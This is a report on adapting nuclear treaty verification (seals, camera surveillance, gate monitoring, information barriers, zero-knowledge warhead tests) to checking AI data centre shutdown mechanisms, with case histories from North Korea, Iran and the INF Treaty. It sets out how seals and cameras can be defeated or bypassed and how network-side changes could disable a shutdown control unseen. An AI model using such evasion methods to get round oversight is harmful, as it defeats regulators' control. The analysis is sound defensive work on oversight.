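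Training can't fix every weakness, because treaty inspections pose what Johnston and colleagues describe as a backwards security problem. In ordinary security, the people who attach the seals own the goods and want to keep intruders out. Under a treaty, the possible cheat owns the goods and the site, has the resources of a state, and is alone with the seals for much of the time. At some sites, inspectors may only watch while the host's staff attach and remove the seals. Few seals, if any, were designed to be installed by someone who might want to defeat them. Surprise inspections help, as does a rule that inspectors keep the used seal parts for later examination.

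The team proposed a solution it called an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal must preserve evidence of opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the cheat time to hide that evidence or replace the seal. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret that only the inspector knows and erases it when someone opens the container. The cheat then has nothing to hide and cannot make a convincing copy without knowing the secret. One prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, displays a code that depends on the minute when someone opens the container. An inspector who did not already know the code could obtain it only by opening the container, so reporting it to headquarters also proves that the inspector did the check.

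Johnston and Warner concede that these seals have their own problems, including battery life, false alarms and the need to protect the secrets. They were too pessimistic in writing that nobody was interested in better seals, since the IAEA has introduced two new ones and EOSS already erased its keys if someone opened its housing.

The same idea works for live monitoring. An intruder can defeat an alarm that reports break-ins by blocking its message. The team's alternative, called the Town Crier method, sends a short "all OK" signal at intervals, and only the inspector knows the correct signal at any moment. If the signal stops or is wrong, the inspector assumes tampering. This is also the fail-closed principle, but a missing signal alerts an inspector instead of stopping a machine.

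An inspector also has to decide whether a seal broke by accident or was broken on purpose. The US laboratory PNNL tested seals for a store of fissile material at Mayak in Russia. Many wire-loop seals failed the mechanical tests, mostly because of the part that secured the wire. Three COBRA seals also failed these tests. Electronic tags tended to fail when exposed to static discharges. If seals often break by accident, a host who breaks one on purpose has a believable excuse, and inspectors may get used to accepting it. Inspectors should therefore test how well a seal survives conditions at the site before relying on it there.

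### How many seals to check

Inspectors with hundreds of seals and a few days on site usually check a random sample. A standard approximation gives the size of the sample:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of sealed items, d is the number that someone has tampered with, and β (beta) is the chance the inspector will accept of missing every tampered item. If the inspector checks n items, each tampered item has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

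Suppose a site has 400 sealed cabinets, someone has tampered with five, and the inspector accepts a 10% chance of missing all five. The fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, so the inspector needs to check about 400 × (1 − 0.631), or 148, cabinets. Almost two thirds of the cabinets can go unchecked.

This calculation assumes that the inspector always recognises tampering on a sampled seal, but Johnston's results cast doubt on that. If each check succeeds only half the time, the chance of catching any one tampered cabinet falls from about 37% to 18.5%. The chance of missing all five is then 0.815 to the fifth power, or about 36%, so the chance of detecting at least one falls from 90% to about 64%. The inspector could restore it to about 90% by checking about 295 cabinets instead of 148.

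The number of cabinets the cheat needs to open makes even more difference.

| Cabinets tampered with, out of 400 | Checks for 90% detection, if every check is reliable | Detection from that many checks, if each works half the time | Detection from checking all 400, if each works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 148 | 64% | 97% |
| 20 | 44 | 68% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well in a nuclear store if a cheat has to take material from many containers to collect enough for a weapon. If opening a single cabinet is enough, the inspector has to check nearly all of them, and even a complete check fails if the inspector doesn't recognise the one defeated seal.

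The last two columns are also optimistic because they treat each check as independent. A cheat who has found a good method will probably use it on every cabinet, and an inspector who doesn't know the method will miss it on every seal. If there is an even chance that the inspector knows it, the chance of detecting tampering with 148 checks, when five cabinets have been tampered with, is half of 90%, or 45%. Checking all 400 raises it only to 50%. In that case, a day spent learning what tampering looks like would help more than another hundred checks.

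### What a seal could show at an AI site

In their early study, Johnston and Garcia observed that computer systems are often highly vulnerable to physical tampering, and proposed using seals to detect it. Seals at several places in an AI data centre could help confirm that a shutdown mechanism has not been tampered with.

The best candidate for a seal is probably a relay that cuts the power to a group of racks, because it does one simple thing and engineers have little reason to touch it for months. An inspector could watch a test of the relay, close its cabinet and attach a seal. If the seal was intact at the next visit, that would be good evidence that nobody had opened the cabinet or replaced the relay. But as with a nuclear container, the seal is useful only if everything around it is also intact. Many racks draw power from two supplies, so the inspector would have to check both, as well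 as the wiring between the relay and the racks. Otherwise some of the servers could get power that bypassed the relay, even if nobody had touched it.

Seals on the server cabinets would be less informative because technicians open the cabinets to replace failed parts. They would break a passive seal so often that a broken one would be very weak evidence of tampering. An electronic seal would work better because it records each opening, and an inspector could compare that record with the company's repair log and ask about any opening that no repair explains. The IAEA already lets a site's own staff attach EOSS seals, provided that inspectors verify them before anyone removes them. Under a similar rule, a technician could reseal a cabinet without waiting for an inspector. But the seal's record would not show what the technician did inside. To rely on the earlier test, the inspector would need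 other evidence of that, such as a recording of the repair, or would have to repeat the test.

Electronic seals would also make it easier to check enough cabinets. A cheat might be able to keep a copy of a model running through a shutdown by tampering with only one cabinet. In a data centre with 400 cabinets, inspectors would have to check 360 for a 90% chance of finding it, which would be slow by hand. Up to 32 EOSS seals can be linked in a chain that an inspector reads through one connection, so 13 chains would cover all 400 cabinets. For crowded stores, the IAEA also has a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a defined area, which it had installed at five facilities by the end of 2024. A curtain across a row of racks might be cheaper than a seal on every door, but technicians in a busy data centre would trigger it constantly.

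How much the defeat figures matter depends on the host. An impatient engineer who bypasses a relay is unlikely to practise faking a seal first, so even a mediocre seal would probably expose the bypass. A company that set out to deceive a regulator would be harder to catch, though several employees would have to keep quiet about an act with no innocent explanation. If the host is a state, Johnston's results are a reason never to rely on seals alone.

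A new AI verifier would also start far behind the IAEA. It would probably buy from the 5,000 or more seals on the commercial market. Johnston's team defeated more seals of this kind than of any other, but only because it tested so many of them. The verifier would need its own secure store of unused seals, reference images that the company could not alter, and inspectors who had handled defeated seals. An organisation that audits billion-dollar companies could afford all this, but neither California's order nor the federal bill mentions it.

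The most serious limit of seals is that they cannot detect changes made over the network. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators switch the machine on and off and update its basic software remotely. A seal on the casing could show that nobody had replaced the controller or connected anything to it by hand. But an engineer with the right password could disable the controller's shutdown function from another city without breaking a seal.

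Seals would not reveal all tampering with the software switches that operators are most likely to use, because no such switch sits entirely inside one cabinet. Engineers could partly solve this by designing some controls so that changing them requires a physical switch inside a sealed box. That might work for the software in a relay controller, which rarely needs an update, but it would be impractical for the software that serves the model, which changes constantly. For that software, an inspector needs evidence from the computers themselves, such as a signed electronic report of which software they are running, or a test of whether the model stops.

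## Cameras, gate monitoring and the loss of continuity in North Korea and Iran

A seal can show that someone opened a cabinet, but a camera can sometimes also show who it was and what they did inside. The IAEA calls the combination "containment and surveillance". Containment means the walls, casks and seals that hold nuclear material in place, and surveillance mostly means cameras watching the space around them. The verification agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) uses both to concentrate measurement on a few key points. Together they give inspectors continuity of knowledge between visits.

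### How inspectors keep a record between visits

When material is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a closed cask, the IAEA's practice is to cover each plausible way out with two devices that no single fault or trick would disable. A power cut can stop a camera but doesn't affect a metal seal, and someone who can forge the seal still has to get past the camera. If each device misses one intrusion in ten and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 100. If they share a weakness, both may miss one in ten, so a second seal of the same type adds little. Full independence is hard to achieve because the host supplies the electricity, controls the site, and can order its staff to remove both seals and cameras.

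Safeguards cameras usually take still pictures at intervals much shorter than the least time needed to remove the item, as they have to if they are to catch its removal. If moving a heavy cask takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will catch the move about six times. The same camera has a one in 20 chance of catching a technician who needs 30 seconds to move a cable. Even at that slow rate, the camera produces about 13,000 pictures in three months.

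According to the IAEA, its newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings, long-lasting batteries and electronically sealed optical sensors, and they authenticate and encrypt their data. To authenticate a picture, the camera uses a secret key to compute a short code from it. If anyone alters the picture, the code no longer matches. Encryption stops outsiders from seeing the picture, but neither measure proves that the camera was pointing at the right thing.

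Some sites transmit their data to the agency, and others store it for inspectors to collect. IAEA figures reproduced by the American Nuclear Society list 1,563 cameras and remote monitoring at 137 of about 1,300 sites. Reviewers compare the pictures with the movements the operator has declared. The software described in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* synchronizes pictures from several cameras so that a reviewer can follow an object from one view to the next.

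When a camera fails, the reviewer has to judge what could have happened during the gap. A two-minute gap is too short to hide a move that takes an hour. If the gap is longer, an intact seal may still show that nothing was removed. If neither the length of the gap nor the seal rules out a removal, the inspector has to measure the material again.

### North Korea: immediate detection and no means of response

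In 2002, the IAEA was monitoring North Korea's plutonium site at Nyongbyon about as closely as it could. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen a small reactor, a fuel factory and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. IAEA inspectors had stayed in the country ever since. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives a date-by-date account of how the monitoring ended.

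On 12 December, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, urged North Korea the same day to leave them in place and proposed a meeting of technical experts. On 21 December, inspectors told him that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor and obstructed the cameras. The next day, it did the same at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium. By 24 December, it had also cut seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. It then told the inspectors to go, and the last two were due to leave on 31 December.

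The monitoring detected tampering almost perfectly. The agency had nine days' written notice and inspectors on site, who brought home all the metal seals that North Korea had cut. But the agency could respond only with letters. It asked North Korea on 21 December to let it attach new seals at once, and on 26 December to let it reinstall the equipment, but got no reply to the second request. By 30 December, it could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

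A fair defence of the cameras is that the agency's job was to warn governments, which were responsible for the response and had some time to act, because separating the plutonium from that many rods takes months. The value of detection therefore depended on how slowly the material could be made into a weapon.

The record was also incomplete from the start, because the agency had never been able to confirm that North Korea declared all its nuclear material in 1992. The seals and cameras could not detect undeclared work elsewhere either. In October 2002, the agency asked North Korea about a secret uranium enrichment programme because the US government had reported it.

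### Iran: recordings that nobody could watch

Monitoring in Iran broke down more slowly. Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, the IAEA used cameras and meters to monitor activities that ordinary safeguards cover less closely, such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later. By 23 February 2021, it had stopped carrying them out altogether.

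Iran and the agency then reached a compromise, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes. The extra cameras would keep running and inspectors would service them every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge.

The arrangement could work only if the recordings survived. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras, and the agency lost data. Iran did not let the agency install replacements until December, so it could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime. Crisis Group quoted Rafael Grossi, who now led the agency, as warning that its confidence in maintaining continuity "had been declining over time".

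On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it was having the extra equipment removed, including 27 cameras. Inspectors took down the first cameras the next day and stored them under seal with their recordings. The IAEA then said that if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings. After a longer gap, it said, it would need much stricter measures.

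Grossi told the IAEA's board in March 2023 that nearly nine months had gone by without the monitoring equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* reports that the agency had just concluded for the first time that it could not restore continuity. It could still try to set new baselines for centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate, but these would carry significant uncertainty.

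Ordinary safeguards still covered the enriched uranium itself until Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had now lost continuity over the country's nuclear material too. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, but the agency could no longer say how much existed or where it was. The bombing caused this gap and Iran has prolonged it, but inspectors lack the same information whoever is responsible.

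Inspectors regained some access in the autumn of 2025, and by November they had visited many of the undamaged sites. Iran then ended the agreement on inspection procedures, and new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Since then, the agency has reported inspections only at the Bushehr power station, in early June and in September.

The agency relies heavily on satellite pictures for the rest. In early 2026, these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

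In November 2026, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. The agency still does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

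### What a new baseline can restore

The arithmetic of an inventory explains why a later inspection cannot simply fill the gap:

stock now = stock at the last check + amount made since − amount used since

While the cameras work, inspectors can estimate how many items there should be and compare that total with what they find. After a gap in monitoring, they can count what the host presents but have no reliable total to compare it with. If an Iranian official showed inspectors 2,000 centrifuge rotors, they could count every one and still not know whether another 500 were in a different city.

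The agency's 2025 report says that it will not be able to restore continuity over centrifuge production, but that the loss of continuity over uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". Inspectors have an estimate of the uranium from June 2025, but no figure that recent for centrifuges. If Iran presented the uranium, they could measure it and compare it with the estimate, although they would also have to work out whether Iran had enriched any more since.

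Inspectors can restart the record from the day they measure a new baseline. How much this helps depends on what they were watching.

| What the lost record covered | What a fresh check can establish | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | The amount and enrichment of what the host presents | Whether the host has made or hidden more |
| Centrifuge production | The number of machines at declared sites | How many the host made and sent elsewhere |
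| A power relay at a data centre | Whether the relay cuts the power today | Whether it would have worked during the gap |
| Servers that hold model weights | Which copies are on them today | Whether anybody took a copy away |

The relay is the easiest case, because nothing accumulates while it is broken. If it fails on Tuesday and passes a test on Friday, the failure did no harm unless someone needed the relay in between. Model weights are more like centrifuges, since a copy taken out of the building on Tuesday still exists on Friday. A fresh test can therefore restore confidence in a shutdown mechanism's function and provide a new baseline for checking its integrity, but it cannot restore confidence in the mechanism's coverage.

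### Watching what leaves a factory

Inspectors can watch a site's exits instead of everything inside it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, including the Soviet SS-20. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked that no vehicle left with an SS-20. Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, in the same way.

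Gate monitoring suits missiles because they can leave a factory only in a large vehicle, so inspectors do not need to see the factory floor. But the Votkinsk factory also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 had a first stage similar to the SS-20's and left the plant in a closed canister, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look inside the canister.

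In March 1990, while the two governments were still arguing over how the scanner should operate, the Soviets sent missiles out of the plant without letting the American inspectors scan them. The inspectors could see the canisters leave but could not stop them or confirm what was inside. The United States protested, the two governments agreed on the procedures, and scanning went ahead.

The inspectors at Votkinsk had no power to stop a lorry, just as those at Nyongbyon had none to protect a seal. The outcome at Votkinsk was probably better because both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and each had inspectors at the other's factory. A Soviet refusal at Votkinsk put Soviet access at Magna at risk. In the dataset of 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

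If a company obstructs inspections, the regulator can't retaliate by expelling the company's inspectors, because the company has none. The regulator can use fines and the courts, which the IAEA lacked in North Korea, but these take time. It could shorten the delay by deciding in advance how it will respond to a broken seal or a missing recording. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for an AI treaty, in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states rarely demand an inspection of a violator with a powerful patron. With an automatic trigger, no state would have to make that demand, though the host could still refuse to let inspectors in.

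Gate monitoring would be modestly useful at a data centre. A camera at the loading bay could record the arrival of new racks of chips, or of a generator that could keep servers running after a shutdown, since both would probably come by lorry. But model weights can leave through a cable, so detecting their removal requires monitoring the network.

### Cameras and access logs at a data centre

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposed linking signed reports from a data centre's chips with tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access, and with verifiable controls on who enters. Some of the technology exists, but only in separate pieces. Aarne called for more research and for precise standards, which governments would need before they could require such a system or write an agreement about it.

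Cameras would help most with physical controls. Suppose an electronic seal records that a relay cabinet was opened. The access log shows whose badge opened the room, and the camera shows whether that person was there and roughly what they did. If the company has a work order for replacing a fan and the pictures show a technician doing that, the inspector can probably accept the visit without repeating the shutdown test. If the pictures show somebody working on the wiring, the inspector should repeat the test. A camera could also record the position of a breaker's handle, although that would not prove that the breaker still controlled the right racks.

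A log that the company controls is weak evidence, so the inspector should own the camera and its signing key, and should receive a copy of each log entry as soon as the system creates it. One reason to pair the log with a camera is that even a log that nobody has altered doesn't show who carried the badge that opened the door.

The company would have good reasons to keep the recordings on its own premises, since they could show employees' faces and screens or help an intruder find the most sensitive equipment. It might propose the same compromise as Iran, with the recordings kept under seal until both sides agree to open them. The company could also send the inspector a digital fingerprint of each day's recordings, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone edited them. The company could still lose the files or refuse to hand them over, so a regulator would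 need to set in advance how long it would wait. The IAEA announced its limit of three to four weeks only after the removal of the cameras had begun, when Iran had little reason to care about it.

Accidental gaps would also be common enough to need a rule. Even at 99.9% availability, which the IAEA's field systems exceed, a camera would be down for almost nine hours a year. A site with 100 cameras would lose about 876 camera-hours a year, or more than two a day on average, and nobody could repeat a shutdown test after every lapse. Four cameras covering only the relay rooms would lose about 35 hours a year, which an inspector could handle, especially if seals covered most of the gaps. This is a good reason to watch a few important rooms closely instead of filming the whole building.

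Like seals, cameras don't detect changes that an engineer makes over the network. Such changes are also too fast for the timetable that nuclear inspectors use. According to the Associated Press, IAEA guidelines call for monthly verification of highly enriched uranium like Iran's. That roughly matches the agency's planning figures, which allow one to three weeks to turn such material into metal parts for a bomb, and one to three months if the host has to extract it from spent fuel first. But Willison lost access to Fable 5 between two messages sent a minute apart. An engineer could disable a software shutdown control about as fast, and restore it just as quickly before an inspector arrived.

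To have the same margin as in the nuclear case, an inspector would have to check the control about every minute, which only an automatic system can do. A monthly test would be enough to catch an engineer's carelessness. But a company might disable the control on the day it received a shutdown order. The regulator would then need to learn of the change within minutes and have another way to stop the system, such as a power relay that the company's software cannot override.

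## Measuring warheads without revealing their design

A monitor that checks a shutdown control every minute has to be close to the company's most valuable systems, so the company will worry about what else the monitor could record. Nuclear-armed states have the same worry about inspections of their warheads. All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so an inspector could try to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. But the same measurements could reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how it is arranged, and every nuclear-armed state keeps those facts highly secret.

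Opening the warhead would reveal even more, so inspectors have to accept some uncertainty, as the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues. Even a host willing to share the data could not do so freely, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Shea reasons in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this also limits what they may show the IAEA.

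Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors under the INF Treaty did use a neutron detector to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked alike from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. Identifying the type of missile this way is much easier than determining whether a particular warhead is genuine.

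No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). New START, which expired in February 2026, limited deployed American and Russian strategic weapons but did not verify that warheads were dismantled. Methods for verifying dismantlement have been tried only in laboratories, demonstrations and exercises.

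### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a measuring system that shows the inspector a yes-or-no answer and hides the data behind it. A detector records the radiation from the object, which usually stays in a closed container. Electronics in a protected enclosure turn the detector's signals into a spectrum, a count of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy, and compare it with a limit that both sides have agreed on. A green light comes on if the object passes, and a red light if it fails.

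Other parts stop the secret data from escaping. An American design reproduced in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) sends the answer to the display through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre, so nobody can use the display to reach the data. A "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the enclosure. The system must also not store the spectrum, or someone could recover it later.

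Suppose the two sides agree that plutonium counts as weapons-grade if it contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. If the true ratio is 15, the light turns green. The inspector learns that the ratio is at least ten, but not that it is 15.

In the attribute approach, an object has to meet a list of agreed criteria. It has two weaknesses. The criteria have to describe real warheads, so they may themselves be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. An object that isn't a warhead could also meet them, such as a lump of the right plutonium that was never part of a weapon.

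The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. That makes faking harder, but the inspector first needs a genuine warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking one at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack will put real warheads on them. This is a good argument, but the host must be willing to let inspectors choose a warhead from a missile that is ready for use. If the system stores the template's measurements, both sides also have to protect the secret data.

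### Who supplies the device, and who handles it last

Both sides have to trust an information barrier. The host needs to know that it leaks no secrets, and checking this is called certification. The inspector needs to know that the light reflects a true measurement, and checking this is called authentication. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides at once.

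The two checks conflict because each gives one side a chance to tamper with the device. If the inspector supplies the device, it might contain a hidden memory that stores the spectrum. The host will want to examine it in private, and could then add a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. If the host supplies the device, it might already contain the switch. The inspector will want time alone with it, and could then add the memory.

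After the measurement, an inspector who wanted to be sure of the result would take the device apart and look for a switch. But the device has just processed secret data, so the host has good reason never to let it leave the site.

### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The aim was for the IAEA to monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while the material was still in classified form. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes four possible scopes for the monitoring. The narrowest would have covered only unclassified material, and the broadest would have tracked warheads from the moment they left their missiles.

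The three parties chose the second level. The agency would accept classified items without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. This avoided the need for a trusted reference warhead, but a green light would have shown only that a container held a militarily significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium, not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, the system had to answer three questions:

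- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it weapons-grade?
- Is its mass above the threshold agreed for that site?

Measuring the energies of the gamma rays would answer the first two questions, and counting neutrons that arrive close together would help establish the mass. The project ended before it had worked out a method for uranium.

The planned inspections would use the barrier only where secrecy required it. Containers would pass the yes-or-no test before entering a conversion plant, where workers would remove the plutonium's secret characteristics. Inspectors could then use ordinary measurements on everything that left the plant. They would also monitor the perimeter and go inside once a year to check that nobody was stockpiling warhead parts.

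American researchers built an attribute measurement system to support the initiative. It tested six properties and used five computers, four to collect data and one to combine the results, according to Kütt and Glaser. In 2000, the Americans demonstrated it to a Russian delegation on a real weapon component. The system first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with its data visible, then measured the secret component with the barrier closed. Afterwards, the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the system measured it again with the barrier closed. This was evidence that closing the barrier did not change the results, but it could not rule out a hidden switch that changed them only for the secret component.

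A later prototype, AVNG, was a large box with red and green lights, and it stopped working if anyone opened it. American and Russian scientists demonstrated it in 2009 and continued testing until 2010, eight years after the initiative had ended. The demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, which was progress on certification. But the IAEA, as the inspector, would still have had to authenticate the box for itself.

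The parties had argued at length about authentication. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the United States and Russia would examine it using methods they would not disclose. Mayhew writes that a country that rejected a device might not explain why or even return it. The working group eventually agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could try this.

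The working group's final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. Shea and Mayhew both blame the outcome mostly on politics, since the new governments in Washington and Moscow had lost interest. Cost was probably not decisive, as one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year. But the report was optimistic about the technology, because nobody had yet shown that the IAEA could trust a box after the host had examined it in secret.

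### A barrier that Britain and Norway built together

Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007, the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a single design for a measuring device, and each country built a copy. The device had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit with red and green lights (Hoibraten 2011). In the first exercise, radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon material, so Norway learned nothing about real weapons.

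The team later adapted the barrier to test whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on real plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, Scotland, attended by inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium samples.

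They also wrote the software in two languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily. A program called a compiler translates Ada for the machine, so an inspector who approves the code must also trust the compiler. The other version was in assembly language, which is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions.

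Using the barrier at a realistic site proved harder than building it. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a facility at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment to plan a set of inspections for an imaginary treaty. The British hosts would not provide building plans or discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well their seals and radiation detector would work on the containers, or whether the host could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The hosts were under instructions to put security first and to help only when asked. A more cooperative host might have produced a better result, but a treaty also needs to work with an uncooperative one.

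Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help both sides trust a device. Joint design mostly settles who supplies the device, but not who handles it last. The two countries describe authenticating equipment and then keeping it under control as elaborate and time-consuming. They also call their information barrier a research tool and acknowledge that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

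### Processors simple enough to check

Information barriers are hard to trust partly because modern electronics have too many places to hide something. One American barrier ran on Windows XP, which neither side could have checked line by line. Kütt and Glaser instead built a barrier from a much simpler machine, the Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. It is so slow and has so little memory that a programmer would struggle to hide anything in it. It was designed before anyone planned to use it in arms control, so its makers are very unlikely to have built in a weakness for that purpose. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The barrier's software takes only about 4,000 bytes.

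The device records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the result with a template, using a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the object's count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's count in the same band. If the template has 100 counts in a band and the object has 110, that band adds 1 to the score. If the object has 150, the band adds 25. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

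Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the pair 150 times. The scores clearly distinguished the cobalt alone from the pair. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two or three minutes. This is good evidence that a very simple computer is enough for such inspections, although the test used small laboratory sources rather than weapon material.

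Using old chips also moves part of the trust problem to the supply chain, because both sides have to be sure that the chip is an unmodified 6502. Kütt and Glaser proposed inspecting it with high-resolution X-rays or finding a way to prove its age. Kowitt and colleagues object that even an old computer runs software that both sides have to authenticate.

### Comparing two objects without recording their secrets

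The methods described so far collect secret data and then try to contain it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed never recording the secret data. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through an object onto a set of detectors. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of its inside, rather like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern, so that each should finish at a total both sides have agreed on, such as 100.

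| Detector | Host's secret preload | Count added by a genuine warhead | Final count | Count added by a fake | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 45 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the final counts. A genuine warhead makes every count 100, which the inspector knew in advance, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The fake leaves a count of 75 at the second detector, which exposes the fraud and also gives the inspector some information about the objects. A host who cheats therefore also risks revealing secrets, as does an honest host who prepares a preload badly.

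Neutron counts vary by chance, and this variation must not reveal the design either. A count that averages 30 typically varies by about 5, and one that averages 70 by about 8. If the host preloaded these detectors with exactly 70 and exactly 30 counts, an inspector who repeated the test many times could work out the pattern from the variation alone. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preloads too, so that they also vary by chance. The total at every detector then varies by about 10, whatever the object's design.

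The host could still try to prepare a preload that matches a fake. To prevent this, the host has to supply one preloaded set for each object, including the trusted reference warhead, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, and all except the reference are fakes. The host prepares nine sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The trick works only if the inspector happens to give the reference its own set, a one in ten chance, or if the test misses a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, give the host's chance of escaping detection as at most:

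P = 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. With ten objects and a β of 10%, a cheating host escapes detection 19% of the time. If the host prepares new detectors and the inspector shuffles them again for each round, the chance of escape falls to about 4% after two rounds and under 1% after three. With only one object and one reference, the chance of escape is 55% per round, and it takes about five rounds to reduce it to 5%.

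Philippe and colleagues also carried out the first physical test. They used detectors with no electronics. Each was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Under their protocol, the inspector chooses which detectors to use and can take the rest home to check. After the test, the inspector can also choose some of the used detectors to be reset and exposed again, to confirm that they work.

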